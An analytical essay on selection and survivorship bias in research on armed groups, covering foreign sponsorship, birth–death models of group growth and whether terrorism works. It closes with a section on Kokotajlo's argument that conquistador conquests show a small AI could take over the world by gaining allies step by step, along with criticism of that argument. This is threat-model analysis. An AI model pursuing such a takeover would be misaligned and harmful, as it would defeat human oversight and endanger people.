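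Only 159 of the 1,014 groups that did not escalate (16%) had sponsors. Of the 328 groups with a sponsor, 169 (52%) escalated, compared with 91 of the 946 (10%) without one. A researcher who guessed from the 260 escalated groups alone that sponsored groups escalate more often would have been right, but only by luck. She might also have missed that nearly half of sponsored groups never escalated, and that some of the deadliest insurgencies, such as the Shining Path in Peru, had no sponsor.

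### Geddes's argument

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, set out the general problem. Political scientists who wanted to explain revolutions or rapid economic growth usually picked a few countries that had experienced them and looked for what those countries shared. Her argument against this has four steps:

1. To explain why some cases had an outcome, a researcher has to find something that they have and that the cases without the outcome lack.
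2. A study of only the cases with the outcome can show what those cases have in common.
3. Whatever they have in common may be just as common among the other cases.
4. Such a study therefore can't show whether the shared feature contributed to the outcome.

Geddes tested this on a popular explanation of economic growth. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments kept trade unions under control, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. She scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, more repressive ones grew faster. Across the developing world, repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

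Drawing cases at random does not always solve the problem. Geddes imagines that in the sixteenth century stronger neighbours conquered every state that failed to adopt some military innovation. A researcher who took a random sample of eighteenth-century states would find the innovation in all of them and could not show that it had mattered. A list of armed groups that requires 25 deaths leaves out the groups that never reached that threshold, so a random sample from it has the same defect.

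Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba made the argument more forcefully in their textbook *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994). They wrote that if every case in a study has the same outcome, "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes of the dependent variable" (the outcome to be explained), and they advised researchers to avoid such studies. Collier and Mahoney point out in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) that the three were more cautious later in the book, where they allowed that such a study might be a useful first step.

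### When the bias matters

Collier and Mahoney agreed that the bias is common and potentially serious, but they thought these critics had treated two problems as one. A researcher who studies only cases with the same outcome is likely to overestimate the importance of whatever those cases share. If the outcomes vary but all lie above some cutoff, a statistical comparison will usually underestimate the cause's effect.

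Studying only escalated groups can also make a cause look weaker than it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose a foreign sponsor adds 20 deaths to a group's worst year, and every group's other advantages add 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, with each amount equally common whether or not the group has a sponsor. Unsponsored groups then average 20 deaths and sponsored groups 40. A dataset with a threshold of 25 deaths keeps only the unsponsored groups with 30 or 40 deaths, which average 35, and the sponsored groups with 30, 40, 50 or 60, which average 45. The apparent effect of sponsorship falls from 20 deaths to 10 because unsponsored groups pass the threshold only if their other advantages are unusually large.

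A historian who reads about the famous insurgencies may therefore overestimate the importance of their sponsors, while a statistician who works from a list limited to groups that escalated underestimates it. Collier and Mahoney add that studying each case more closely does not remove the statistician's bias, because it cannot make the recorded groups typical of all groups.

They also doubted that Geddes had demonstrated selection bias in the research on growth. In her data, the relationship between repression and growth was stronger among the fast-growing East Asian countries than in the wider sample, whereas selecting only fast-growing countries should weaken it. They suspected that she had omitted some relevant countries and misclassified others. They tentatively concluded that repression and growth would also be correlated in the wider sample if those countries were added and the others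 reclassified, but they did not publish new calculations.

The study of revolutions raised the same question of which cases to compare. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Theda Skocpol argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that foreign military pressure helped cause nearly all revolutionary crises. Geddes tested this on nine Latin American countries where she thought landowners and peasants fitted Skocpol's theory. These countries suffered eight defeats in which they lost territory or an enemy invaded. Only one, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

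Collier and Mahoney replied that Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia. If different causes operate in former colonies, the Latin American cases provide little evidence about her theory. Geddes had not explained why Skocpol's limits were wrong.

The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon made a different objection in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), arguing that Geddes's data support Skocpol if military threat merely makes revolution more likely. In a rough calculation, nine countries over about 160 years give 72 twenty-year periods. If eight of these followed a defeat, revolution occurred in 1 of 8 periods after a defeat (12.5%) and in 2 of the other 64 (3%). One revolution is very little evidence, but the difference is in the direction Skocpol expected. Sekhon still accepted Geddes's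 criticism of the original study, because Skocpol had not provided the data needed for this comparison.

### Do sponsors cause groups to escalate?

Although the comparison includes the failures, the gap between 52% and 10% doesn't prove that sponsorship causes escalation. Sponsors may prefer groups that were likely to escalate anyway. Rubin and Malone found that groups were more likely to have a sponsor if their first members included former soldiers, police officers or rebels, or if they had a political wing. France secretly supplied the American revolutionaries from 1776, but allied with them openly only after they won at Saratoga.

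Some sponsors also arrived too late to have started the war. Rubin and Malone cite figures from Belgin San-Akca on 126 foreign-supported groups that fought civil wars between 1970 and 2010. Of these, 81 (64%) first received support before they reached 25 deaths, and the other 45 received it later. If the same share of the 169 sponsored groups that escalated received support late, about 60 had no sponsor when they escalated. Counting those 60 as unsponsored narrows the gap but leaves it large, with 41% of sponsored groups escalating (109 of 268) against 15% of unsponsored groups (151 of 1,006).

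Rubin and Malone argue that the characteristics of groups explain most of what remains. They reasoned that if sponsorship is critical, knowing whether a group had a sponsor should greatly improve a prediction that already uses the characteristics associated with sponsorship. They fitted three statistical models to 1,082 of the pairings and tested them on pairings they had held back. Each model's score can be read as the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random pairing that escalated than to a random one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

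| Information in the model | Score on the held-back pairings | Deviance on the 1,082 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship only | 0.72 | 897.06 |
| Characteristics of the group and its region | 0.897 | 782.47 |
| Those characteristics and sponsorship | 0.921 | 691.85 |

Adding sponsorship raised the score by only 0.024, which Rubin and Malone considered too little for sponsorship to be critical. But the last column suggests that sponsorship matters more than they thought. Adding it lowered deviance, which measures how badly a model fits the data, by about 90.6. A variable unrelated to escalation would lower deviance by about 1 on average, and by more than 11 only about once in a thousand samples. Groups that fight the same state are not fully independent, so chance could produce larger drops than these, but probably not one of 90.6. Rubin and Malone's claim that sponsorship did not significantly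 improve the fit contradicts their own figures.

The deviance also gives a rough idea of how much of the gap the other characteristics explain. If the 1,082 pairings escalated as often as the full sample, a model with no information about any group would have a deviance of about 1,095. Adding sponsorship to that model lowers the deviance by about 198, but adding it to a model that already includes the other characteristics lowers it by only 91. On this measure, those characteristics account for slightly more than half of what sponsorship appears to explain. That supports part of Rubin and Malone's argument, but sponsorship still has a substantial connection to escalation that the other characteristics don't account for.

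Neither test can show how much of that connection is causal. The dataset has no dates for sponsorship, so sponsors who arrived after a war began improve the fit even though they didn't cause it. But a group may have used a sponsor's money to build its political wing, in which case controlling for the political wing would hide part of the sponsor's effect. Sponsored groups would probably have escalated more often than others even without help, and the help probably made some difference.

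### Ethnicity and rebellion in Uganda

Researchers who study only escalated groups can identify a real cause of escalation but misjudge the stage at which it matters. Many well-known rebellions draw on a single ethnic group, and a prominent theory holds that excluding ethnic groups from power leads them to rebel. In *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start?* (2017), Lewis argues that the usual evidence cannot show how such rebellions begin, because it omits rebels who failed before they committed much violence. Her evidence on every rebel group she could find in Uganda since 1986 indicates that ethnic mobilisation was unimportant when groups first formed but mattered later.

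Her dissertation's explanation is that civilians decide whether to inform on a new rebel group mainly from what other civilians tell them. Ethnic ties affect who talks to whom, so they can help determine whether a group survives even if they did not lead anyone to start it.

Suppose ten groups form in areas where ethnic ties link most villagers and ten form in areas where they do not. Five survive where ties are strong and one survives where they are weak. In a dataset that includes only the survivors, rebellions would appear to start five times as often where ethnic ties are strong, even though the same number started in both kinds of area. A government that relied on this dataset and looked for new groups only where ties are strong would miss half of them.

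The sixteen groups show that a link between ethnicity and recorded rebellion is weak evidence about why groups form, since the same link would appear if ethnicity only helped them survive long enough to be recorded. But a sample this small, from one country, can't show that ethnic exclusion never leads people to rebel.

### Which failures belong in the comparison

Researchers who add negative cases, meaning groups that did not escalate, have to decide which of them could have escalated. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz 2004) proposes including only cases in which the outcome was possible. An organization that had no chance of starting a civil war doesn't help explain why rebel groups fail. The paper suggests treating a case as relevant if at least one suspected cause of the outcome was present, unless something known to prevent the outcome was also present.

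Irrelevant cases can make a cause look stronger than it is. Most of the doubtful groups in the sponsorship table are probably among the 855 that had no sponsor and did not escalate. If 300 of those could never have fought a civil war, excluding them would raise the escalation rate for unsponsored groups from 10% to 14% (91 of 646). A researcher would have to exclude about 769 of the 855 (90%) before unsponsored groups escalated as often as sponsored ones. The choice of negative cases therefore affects the size of the gap but is unlikely to account for all of it.

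The principle is harder to apply when causes only change the odds of an outcome. *Appendix F*, a note on case selection from a study that uses this kind of theory, calls the principle more useful for theories that sort cases into types. If no outcome is impossible, researchers have to decide how unlikely it must be before a case is irrelevant.

Deciding which groups could have escalated can reintroduce selection on the outcome. A researcher who saw the Lord's Resistance Army in its first months might have excluded it as hopeless. If she excludes similar bands because she knows they failed, she removes the failures she needs for comparison. She should therefore judge each group's potential to escalate by what people could have known when it formed, and apply the same rule to the groups that later succeeded.

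### When successful cases are enough

Some claims about escalation can be tested without studying groups that failed to escalate. Geddes's argument assumes that a researcher wants to know what separates successes from failures. Dion's *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (1998) defends selecting cases by their outcome for a different purpose, testing whether a condition is necessary. For example, the claim that no group can escalate without a foreign sponsor can be tested by looking for groups that escalated without one. Groups that failed to escalate are irrelevant because the claim allows them to fail with or without a sponsor.

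The claim about sponsors fails this test, since 91 of the 260 pairings that escalated had no known sponsor. Some of the 91 may have had secret sponsors, so a careful researcher would check several of them before rejecting the claim. But she would not need to look at any of the 1,014 pairings that did not escalate.

A few cases can also fairly strongly support the claim that a condition is necessary. Suppose a researcher thinks a condition is equally likely to be necessary or to be present in only half of all successes. If she examines five randomly chosen successes and finds it in all of them, the chance that it is necessary rises from 50% to 97%, because a condition present in half of successes would appear in all five only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). If the alternative were that it is present in 90% of successes, the same five cases would raise the chance only to 63%.

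A condition may be necessary for success but explain very little about it. Every rebel group that captured a capital had members who could walk, but so did the groups that failed. To find out whether a necessary condition helps predict success, researchers need to know how many failed groups also met it.

### Does terrorism work?

The debate over whether terrorism works shows that adding failures to a study may not be enough to make the sample representative. Robert Pape, a political scientist, argued that suicide terrorism was spreading because terrorists had learned that it works. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz titled a book *Why Terrorism Works*. Max Abrahms objected that such writers concentrated on a few famous victories. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), he examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as terrorist organisations since 2001.

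According to Daniel Pipes's summary in the Middle East Forum's *The Limits of Terrorism*, the 28 groups had 42 political goals and achieved three (7%). Two of the 28 groups (also 7%) had a success. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, drove out international peacekeepers in 1984 and Israeli forces in 1985 and 2000, and the Tamil Tigers partly succeeded in winning control of areas of Sri Lanka after 1990. Abrahms also found that groups that mainly attacked military targets did better than those that mainly attacked civilians.

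His figure is a useful correction to a list of victories, but it doesn't measure how often newly formed terrorist groups succeed. The State Department's list leaves out groups that collapsed before it was drawn up, which makes success look too common. It also leaves out groups that had already won and given up violence, such as the African National Congress, which by 2001 had governed South Africa for seven years. That omission has the opposite effect. The two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much from the 28 groups alone.

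Later critics questioned whether achieving a group's main goals is the right test. In *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), Eric Gould and Esteban Klor found that attacks made Israelis in the affected areas more willing to give up territory, though attacks beyond a certain level had the opposite effect. In *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), Jakana Thomas studied civil wars in Africa and found that rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to get negotiations and concessions. These results are consistent with Abrahms's count, since a group can win concessions and still fall far short of its goals. Thomas studied rebels who were already fighting civil wars, so her findings may not apply to groups too weak to start one.

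Abrahms's comparison of targets has a problem that also arose with foreign sponsors. Groups may attack civilians because they are too weak to fight an army, and their weakness may also be why they fail. To show that attacking civilians reduces a group's chances of success, a researcher would have to compare groups that were about equally strong when they chose their targets.

### What a single case can show

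Geddes still thought that studying individual successes was ideal for working out how events happened and for suggesting causes to test in a larger comparison. Collier and Mahoney add that when researchers know little about an outcome, a close study of one or two cases may be more useful than a broad comparison based on poor measurements.

The sponsorship table cannot show that sponsors sometimes build a group instead of looking for one that is already strong. Rhodesia and South Africa helped create Renamo in Mozambique because they wanted the country to stop supporting rebels against them. A sponsor can also give a group a great deal of help without improving its chances much. In Angola, American and South African support for the UNITA rebels prompted the Soviet Union and Cuba to help the government, which roughly preserved the military balance. Neither case shows how often these things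 happen, but both suggest what researchers should measure.

Histories of failed groups can be as informative as those of groups that escalated. *Negative Case Selection*, an article on combining comparisons with case studies, argues for examining failures more widely than the standard advice recommends. If a group had a sponsor, veteran fighters and a weak opponent but still collapsed, its history may reveal a cause that researchers had overlooked.

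A single success can also prove that something is possible. In December 1956 Fidel Castro landed in Cuba with 81 other men. Government troops killed, captured or scattered most of them within days, and about twenty regrouped in the mountains. Just over two years later, the dictator Fulgencio Batista fled and Castro's movement took power, which showed that so small a band could bring down a government.

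Che Guevara, one of the survivors, generalized from Cuba in *Guerrilla Warfare* (1960), arguing that a small group of fighters need not wait for the conditions for revolution because it could help create them. Guerrillas across Latin America tried to repeat the Cuban success, and most of their movements collapsed early. Guevara took about fifty fighters into the Bolivian countryside, where he won almost no support from the peasants. Bolivian soldiers captured and shot him in October 1967.

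## How a few large groups arise from many small ones

If enough small groups start out, a few will grow large by chance alone, and their histories will look like steady success. Castro's band recovered after losing most of its men and Guevara's did not. Castro may well have done something better, but the difference could also be due to chance.

### Growth without an advantage

Suppose every armed group starts as one cell, a small team that plans and acts together. A cell splits in two when it has recruited enough people, and disappears when the police arrest its members or they go home. Each of these happens at an average rate of once a year per cell. A group ends when its last cell disappears. No group has better leaders, more money or a weaker enemy than any other.

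Mathematicians call this a linear birth–death process. Davison, Hautphenne and Kraus (2018), in *Parameter estimation for discretely-observed linear birth-and-death processes*, give exact formulas for it, which with both rates at once a year become:

- chance that a group survives to year t = 1/(1 + t)
- average size of the survivors = 1 + t cells
- share of survivors with more than k cells = (t/(1 + t))^k

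If 1,000 groups start with one cell each, about 100 survive after nine years. The survivors have 10 cells on average, and about 4 of them have more than 30. The expected total is still 1,000 cells.

A historian who studied only the 100 survivors would find that they had grown from one cell to an average of ten in nine years, or about 29% a year (10^(1/9) ≈ 1.29), even though the expected growth rate is zero. If she studied only the four groups with more than 30 cells, which would have about 40 each, she would infer growth of 51% a year.

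The growth would also look steady. The average group still active has two cells after one year, three after two years and four after three. In a million simulated histories of a similar process in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025), the average size of the surviving populations rose in a straight line. Yet every one of these groups will eventually die out, because extinction is certain whenever births and deaths balance in this way, according to a theorem in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017).

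Real gangs vary in size more than the groups in this model. After nine years in the model, groups with more than 60 cells are about 24 times as rare as groups with more than 30. Among Thrasher's Chicago gangs, each doubling in size made a gang only about 2.5 times as rare. Real groups differ in age and sometimes merge, and some probably do have advantages.

### Why survivors seem to start fast

The yearly averages above include groups that were still active in a given year but failed later. If the historian instead traced the 100 final survivors back to their beginnings, she would find that they had 2.8 cells on average after one year, 7 after four years and 9.8 after eight. They nearly tripled in size in their first year and grew by 2% in their last, so she might credit them with a brilliant founding strategy that had stopped working.

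One arrest is enough to end a group with only one cell, so most of the groups that lasted nine years had a first cell that happened to split early.

Biologists call this effect the "push of the past". Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, studied it in the fossil record, where species split and go extinct much as cells do in the model. They showed that a surviving lineage appears to grow at a rate of about (2 − s) × λ at first, where λ is the splitting rate and s is the chance of surviving to the end of the period. For the armed groups above, the apparent rate is (2 − 0.1) × 1, or 1.9 a year, although the true net growth rate is zero.

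In Budd and Mann's main example, a single species has 10,000 living descendants after 500 million years. At first, the lineage seems to diversify about 100 times faster than its true average. Only 2.1% of lineages with the same rates would last as long. *Trees of Unusual Size* adds that researchers make the bias worse when they choose large groups of species to study, because a group that is large today probably had a lucky start.

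A fast start in the history of a famous insurgency is weak evidence that the insurgents were better than others at recruiting, because historians would find fast starts among the surviving groups even if all groups were equally good at it.

### When cells have a small advantage

Now suppose that cells split 1.2 times a year and still disappear once a year. *Convergence Rates for the Degree Distribution in a Dynamic Network Model* (2015) gives the chance that a group with m cells eventually dies out:

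chance of dying out = (rate of disappearing / rate of splitting)^m

A new group with one cell has a 1/1.2, or 5 in 6, chance of dying out, and so a 1 in 6 chance of lasting indefinitely. A group with ten cells dies out only if the descendants of all ten do. The probability of that is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, so the group has about an 84% chance of lasting.

| | No advantage (1.0 and 1.0) | Small advantage (1.2 and 1.0) |
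|---|---|---|
| Surviving after nine years | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | about 193 of 1,000 (19%) |
| Average size of survivors | 10 cells | about 31 cells |
| Yearly growth inferred from survivors | 29% | 47% |
| True expected yearly growth | 0% | 22% |
| Chance that a one-cell group lasts indefinitely | 0% | 17% |
| Chance that a ten-cell group lasts indefinitely | 0% | 84% |

In the population with the advantage, 5 in 6 new groups fail, and 57% of those failures happen in the first year. About 20 of every 100 new groups reach ten cells at some point, and 17 of those 20 never die out. A government that applied the overall failure rate to a group that already had ten cells would greatly overestimate the group's chance of failing.

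Early failures are therefore a poor guide to the prospects of a group that has got past the first stage. The recorded base rates follow a similar pattern. In the Armed Groups Dataset, 6.1% of all pairings reached 1,000 deaths in a year, compared with 30% of those that had passed 25 deaths. This doesn't prove that size protected the groups that passed 25 deaths, because they may have been stronger from the beginning.

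The later stages could also be harder than the model implies. It keeps the rates constant however large a group grows, but a real government may leave a small group to the police and send the army after a large one. If that response made each cell in a ten-cell group disappear at a rate of 1.3 per year, the group would tend to shrink despite its early growth. Researchers therefore have to measure failure at each stage separately.

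A small sample would also make it hard to tell whether groups had an advantage. Of sixteen groups, the number Lewis found in Uganda, an average of about 1.6 would survive nine years without the advantage and 3.1 with it. Chance could easily hide a difference that small.

### Risky tactics that seem to work

Chance can make a useless tactic look effective. The management scholar Jerker Denrell argued this about companies in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers mostly see firms that survived, and books and the business press focus on the most successful of those. Denrell showed that this "undersampling of failure" can make risky practices look good even when they are unrelated to performance, because many of the firms that took the same risks and lost have disappeared.

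The birth–death model gives the same result for armed groups. Suppose 1,000 groups are bold, so that their cells split twice a year and disappear twice a year, while another 1,000 are cautious, and their cells do each only once every two years. Neither kind grows on average. After nine years:

| | Bold groups | Cautious groups |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving | about 53 of 1,000 (5.3%) | about 182 of 1,000 (18.2%) |
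| Average size of survivors | 19 cells | 5.5 cells |
| More than 30 cells | about 10 of 1,000 (1%) | fewer than 1 of 1,000 |

Nearly all the groups with more than 30 cells are bold. Someone who interviewed their leaders might recommend boldness to anyone starting a rebellion, although bold groups are less than a third as likely to survive as cautious ones.

Adding the failures to the study may not fully correct survivorship bias. Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when they know as much about the failure as about the success. It is easy, for example, to call Castro's landing visionary and Guevara's expedition reckless.

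### How much is luck?

Rubin and Malone's results count against the view that luck alone decides which groups escalate. If it did, nothing recorded about a group at its founding would predict escalation better than guessing. Their model, based on characteristics of groups and their regions, scored 0.897 on pairings it had not seen, where guessing scores 0.5. If the model's risk estimates formed two bell curves of equal width, one for pairings that escalated and one for the rest, about 170 of the 260 riskiest pairings, out of 1,274, would have escalated.

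Together, the characteristics and foreign sponsorship reduce the deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits, by about 37% (from about 1,095 to 692). The unexplained remainder could be due to luck, a leader's skill, or some other trait that the dataset doesn't record.

Some of the predictive power may also come from traits that groups acquired because they had grown. Rubin and Malone acknowledge that their data do not show how an organisation changed during a conflict. *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* compares the survival of lineages to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler keeps betting until his money runs out. The same mathematics shows how misleading an acquired trait can be.

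A one-cell group with no advantage has a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching ten cells and a 1 in 30 chance of ever reaching thirty. Suppose each group sets up a political wing when it reaches ten cells, that the wing has no effect, and that a group has escalated once it reaches thirty. Of 1,000 groups, about 100 form a wing and 33 of those escalate, while none of the 900 without a wing does. A prediction based only on whether a group has a wing would score about 0.97, better than Rubin and Malone's model.

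Their data on first members are less open to this objection, since a group's later success can't change whether its founders had been soldiers. Success can still affect what researchers know, because journalists investigate the origins of groups that become famous more closely.

The same problem affects Asal and Shkolnik's (2024) comparison of 140 insurgent groups, *Crossing Battle Death Lines*. They found that holding territory and raising money through crime were the main factors associated with how many battle deaths a group inflicted. Territory and money help a group fight, but a group that already fights well can also seize more of both.

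Governments affect the outcome too. The Conversation's *Why some terror campaigns escalate to civil war and others don't* reports that escalation was more likely when the state used repression and when the group varied its methods of attack, and less likely when the state spent more on health, education and welfare. Malone argued in her dissertation that states sometimes misjudge an emerging group and respond in ways that lead to civil war. Such a mistake is a matter of luck for the group, but a researcher who studied governments might have predicted it.

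### Growth and survival in terrorist groups

In *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) looked for a common pattern of growth in nearly 400 organisations active between 1968 and 2008. The more attacks an organisation had carried out, the less time passed before the next one. Their explanation is that attacks attract recruits, who form new cells. Each cell takes as long as before to plan an attack, but more cells are planning at once. In their simulation of 10,000 organisations, this feedback alone produced exponential growth.

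The simulation leaves out arrests, desertions and everything else that shrinks a group, so it covers only the splitting half of the birth–death model. The full model suggests another possible reason why groups speed up. Even if attacks brought in no recruits, the groups that lasted for dozens of attacks would mostly be those that had happened to grow. Clauset and Gleditsch also found that religious organisations sped up fastest, which suggests that a group's character has some effect on its growth.

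The number of deaths per attack did not rise with a group's size or experience, so an attack by a small group was as likely to be extremely deadly as one by a large group. Chance therefore partly determines which small groups pass a threshold such as 25 deaths, which the Real IRA passed with one bomb.

Phillips's data on how long terrorist groups last allow a rough test of whether luck alone could explain which groups survive. If no group has an advantage, and every cell splits at rate r and disappears at the same rate, a group's chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + rt). We can estimate r from the share of groups that fail in their first year, then use it to predict how many of the remaining groups should fail by their tenth year.

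| Dataset | Failed in first year | Predicted failures by year ten among the rest | Actual failures by year ten among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 25% | 69% | 62% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 26% | 70% | 35% |
| Phillips | 28% | 72% | 58% |
| Dugan | 74% | 87% | 78% |

In all four datasets, groups that outlived their first year did better than chance alone would predict. They may have gained an advantage by then, or groups may have differed from the start, with the weak ones failing first. Some of the gap could also come from how researchers treated groups still active when the data ended. The prediction from chance alone is within ten percentage points of the observed result in two datasets and far off in one, so chance may explain much of the pattern of survival but probably not all of it.

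### Thirty groups against one government

With the small advantage described earlier, a ten-cell group has an 84% chance of lasting. Ten separate one-cell groups have exactly the same chance that at least one of them lasts, even though each will probably fail. If n groups each have a chance p of reaching some stage, and their fates are independent, then:

chance that at least one reaches it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

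If each of 30 groups has a 6.1% chance of reaching 1,000 deaths in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 85%. With 11 groups, it is about 50%. A government facing 30 such groups therefore has to prepare for a war, even though any given group is unlikely to start one.

The chance is lower for taking power or founding a state. If 1% to 5% of groups manage it, the chance that at least one of 30 does is between 26% and 79%. This range is wide only because the base rate is uncertain.

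Unrecorded groups affect the chance that at least one group escalates less than they affect the base rate. If half of all groups go unrecorded and none of those escalates, the base rate falls from 6.1% to 3.1%. But 30 recorded groups then imply 60 groups in all, and the chance that at least one reaches 1,000 deaths remains about 85%. Using the lower rate reduces that chance only if the 30 groups already include those that would normally go unrecorded.

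### Groups that succeed or fail together

Groups that fight the same government at the same time do not have independent outcomes. If the army mutinies, all of them benefit. Rubin and Malone allowed for this by treating pairings with the same target state as related when they calculated the uncertainty of their estimates.

Suppose a country's army has a 20% chance of collapsing. If it collapses, each of 30 groups has a 26.5% chance of reaching 1,000 deaths. Otherwise each has a 1% chance. The average chance is still 6.1% (0.2 × 26.5% + 0.8 × 1%). The table compares this case with one where the groups' outcomes are completely independent and one where all the groups always have the same outcome.

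| How the 30 groups' fates are related | Expected number that reach 1,000 deaths | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.8 | 85% | 3% |
| Dependent on the army | 1.8 | 41% | 19% |
| Identical | 1.8 | 6.1% | 6.1% |

Correlation of this kind makes it more likely both that no group escalates and that many do at once. A government that assumed groups escalate independently would overestimate its chance of facing at least one large war and underestimate its chance of facing five. The base rate alone can't show which row of the table applies to a country.

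For a given chance per group, rivalry makes it more likely that at least one group succeeds. If ten groups each have a 6.1% chance and only one can succeed, because the winner destroys or absorbs the others, the chance that one does is 61%. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 47%.

Shared conditions also reduce the protection that comes with size. The 84% figure for a ten-cell group assumes that its cells fail independently, but one informer or one captured membership list may expose them all. If such an event had a 5% chance each year, at most 60% of groups of any size would last ten years (0.95^10).

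*Survival of branching processes in random environments* (2011) analyses populations whose members all go through the same good and bad periods. When those periods balance out in the long run, the populations that survive still grow as if births outnumbered deaths. A population that dies out after a long life typically stays large until a sudden change in conditions destroys it. If an armed group followed this pattern, its size the year before it ended would have given little warning.

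### Outcomes that have never happened

Sometimes a researcher wants the chance of an outcome that no group in the record has reached. The rule of three, which gave the limits for the Chicago and Montreal groups, puts the chance of success per attempt below about 3/n after n independent failures. It comes from asking how large that chance, p, could be while still leaving a 5% probability of n failures in a row:

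(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

For the 45 religious groups in Jones and Libicki's data that had ended without a victory, the rule gives a limit of 6.7% (3/45), and the exact figure is 6.4%.

Both figures assume that the 45 groups were independent. If they had belonged to 15 movements, and the groups within each movement always succeeded or failed together, there would have been only 15 independent attempts, and the exact limit would be 18%. The rule also assumes that any success would have been recorded.

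Ruling out a small chance takes many observed failures. To show that an outcome has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per group, a researcher needs about 3,000 independent groups that all failed to reach it. The Armed Groups Dataset has 1,274 usable pairings, so an outcome that occurred in none of them could still have a chance of up to 0.24% per pairing. If the true chance were that high, another 1,000 pairings would have about a 90% chance of producing the first case.

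The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate. To estimate the rate itself, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the formula (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts. For 0 successes in 45 attempts, it gives 2.1%. If nobody has ever attempted something, the rule of three gives no limit and Laplace's formula gives 50%, which comes entirely from his starting assumption that every possible success rate is equally likely.

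## Historical conquests as evidence about AI takeover

Some arguments that an AI could take over the world rest on historical cases in which small forces made large conquests. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses three of them. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and he and his allies captured the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

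Kokotajlo, then at the research project AI Impacts, concluded that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly. Such a force can win even with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place it invades, and internal quarrels, as long as its technology and cunning are somewhat better than its enemies'. He inferred that a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes think, but warned that the cases prove nothing about AI.

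Kokotajlo argued that conquerors win one fight, gain allies, and use those allies in the next, so they do not have to beat everyone at once. He was responding to a view he described in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. On that view, an AI would need godlike abilities to become stronger than everyone else combined, because it would start in a laboratory with hardly any money or other resources.

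### Three successes from one peninsula

Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of cherry-picking his cases. He granted that history has many great conquerors and that some may just have been lucky. But he thought it could hardly be a coincidence that three men from the same small region conquered three separate empires within a few decades, followed by dozens of lesser conquerors. He also denied that the conquistadors had failed often. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean where they could have tried and failed.

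His other defence was that he had predicted the third case before finding it. He had never heard of Afonso when he started writing. He reasoned from Cortés and Pizarro that someone else had probably done something similar at around the same time, and he found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching.

This is better than choosing all three cases in advance, and it is some evidence that such conquests were concentrated in one time and place. But he was looking for a success he had predicted, so he could not learn from the search how many other expeditions had failed. The concentration does not rule out luck either, because Spain and Portugal may also have made most of the attempts. If they sent out 60 expeditions, each with a 5% chance of a spectacular conquest, we would expect three such conquests. The defence therefore depends on whether few expeditions failed.

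### Disease, ports and allies

Most of the early criticism concerned disease. Matthew Barnett, whose objections helped lead Kokotajlo to edit the essay, argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main reason the Aztec and Inca empires fell. Smallpox reached the Andes before Pizarro and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir. Two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century.

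Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso. He also argued that even if disease had cut the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90%, the conquistadors would still have beaten opponents a thousand times their size instead of ten thousand. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses too. Kokotajlo then pointed out that the death toll at the time of the conquests was probably closer to 50%, and that he knew of no small band that had taken over a European country during the Black Death.

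He edited the essay twice. The first time, he qualified the conclusion with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." The second time, after reading three long history books, he withdrew the qualification and declared the original claims correct.

Before he started reading, he posted forecasts of his conclusions in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He gave an 80% chance that he would conclude Cortés had a better than 10% chance of winning without the smallpox epidemic. After reading, he put Cortés's chance at "definitely" above 10% and "possibly" above 50%, because Cortés had controlled Mexico through its captive emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and because the disease also killed many of Cortés's allies in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs.

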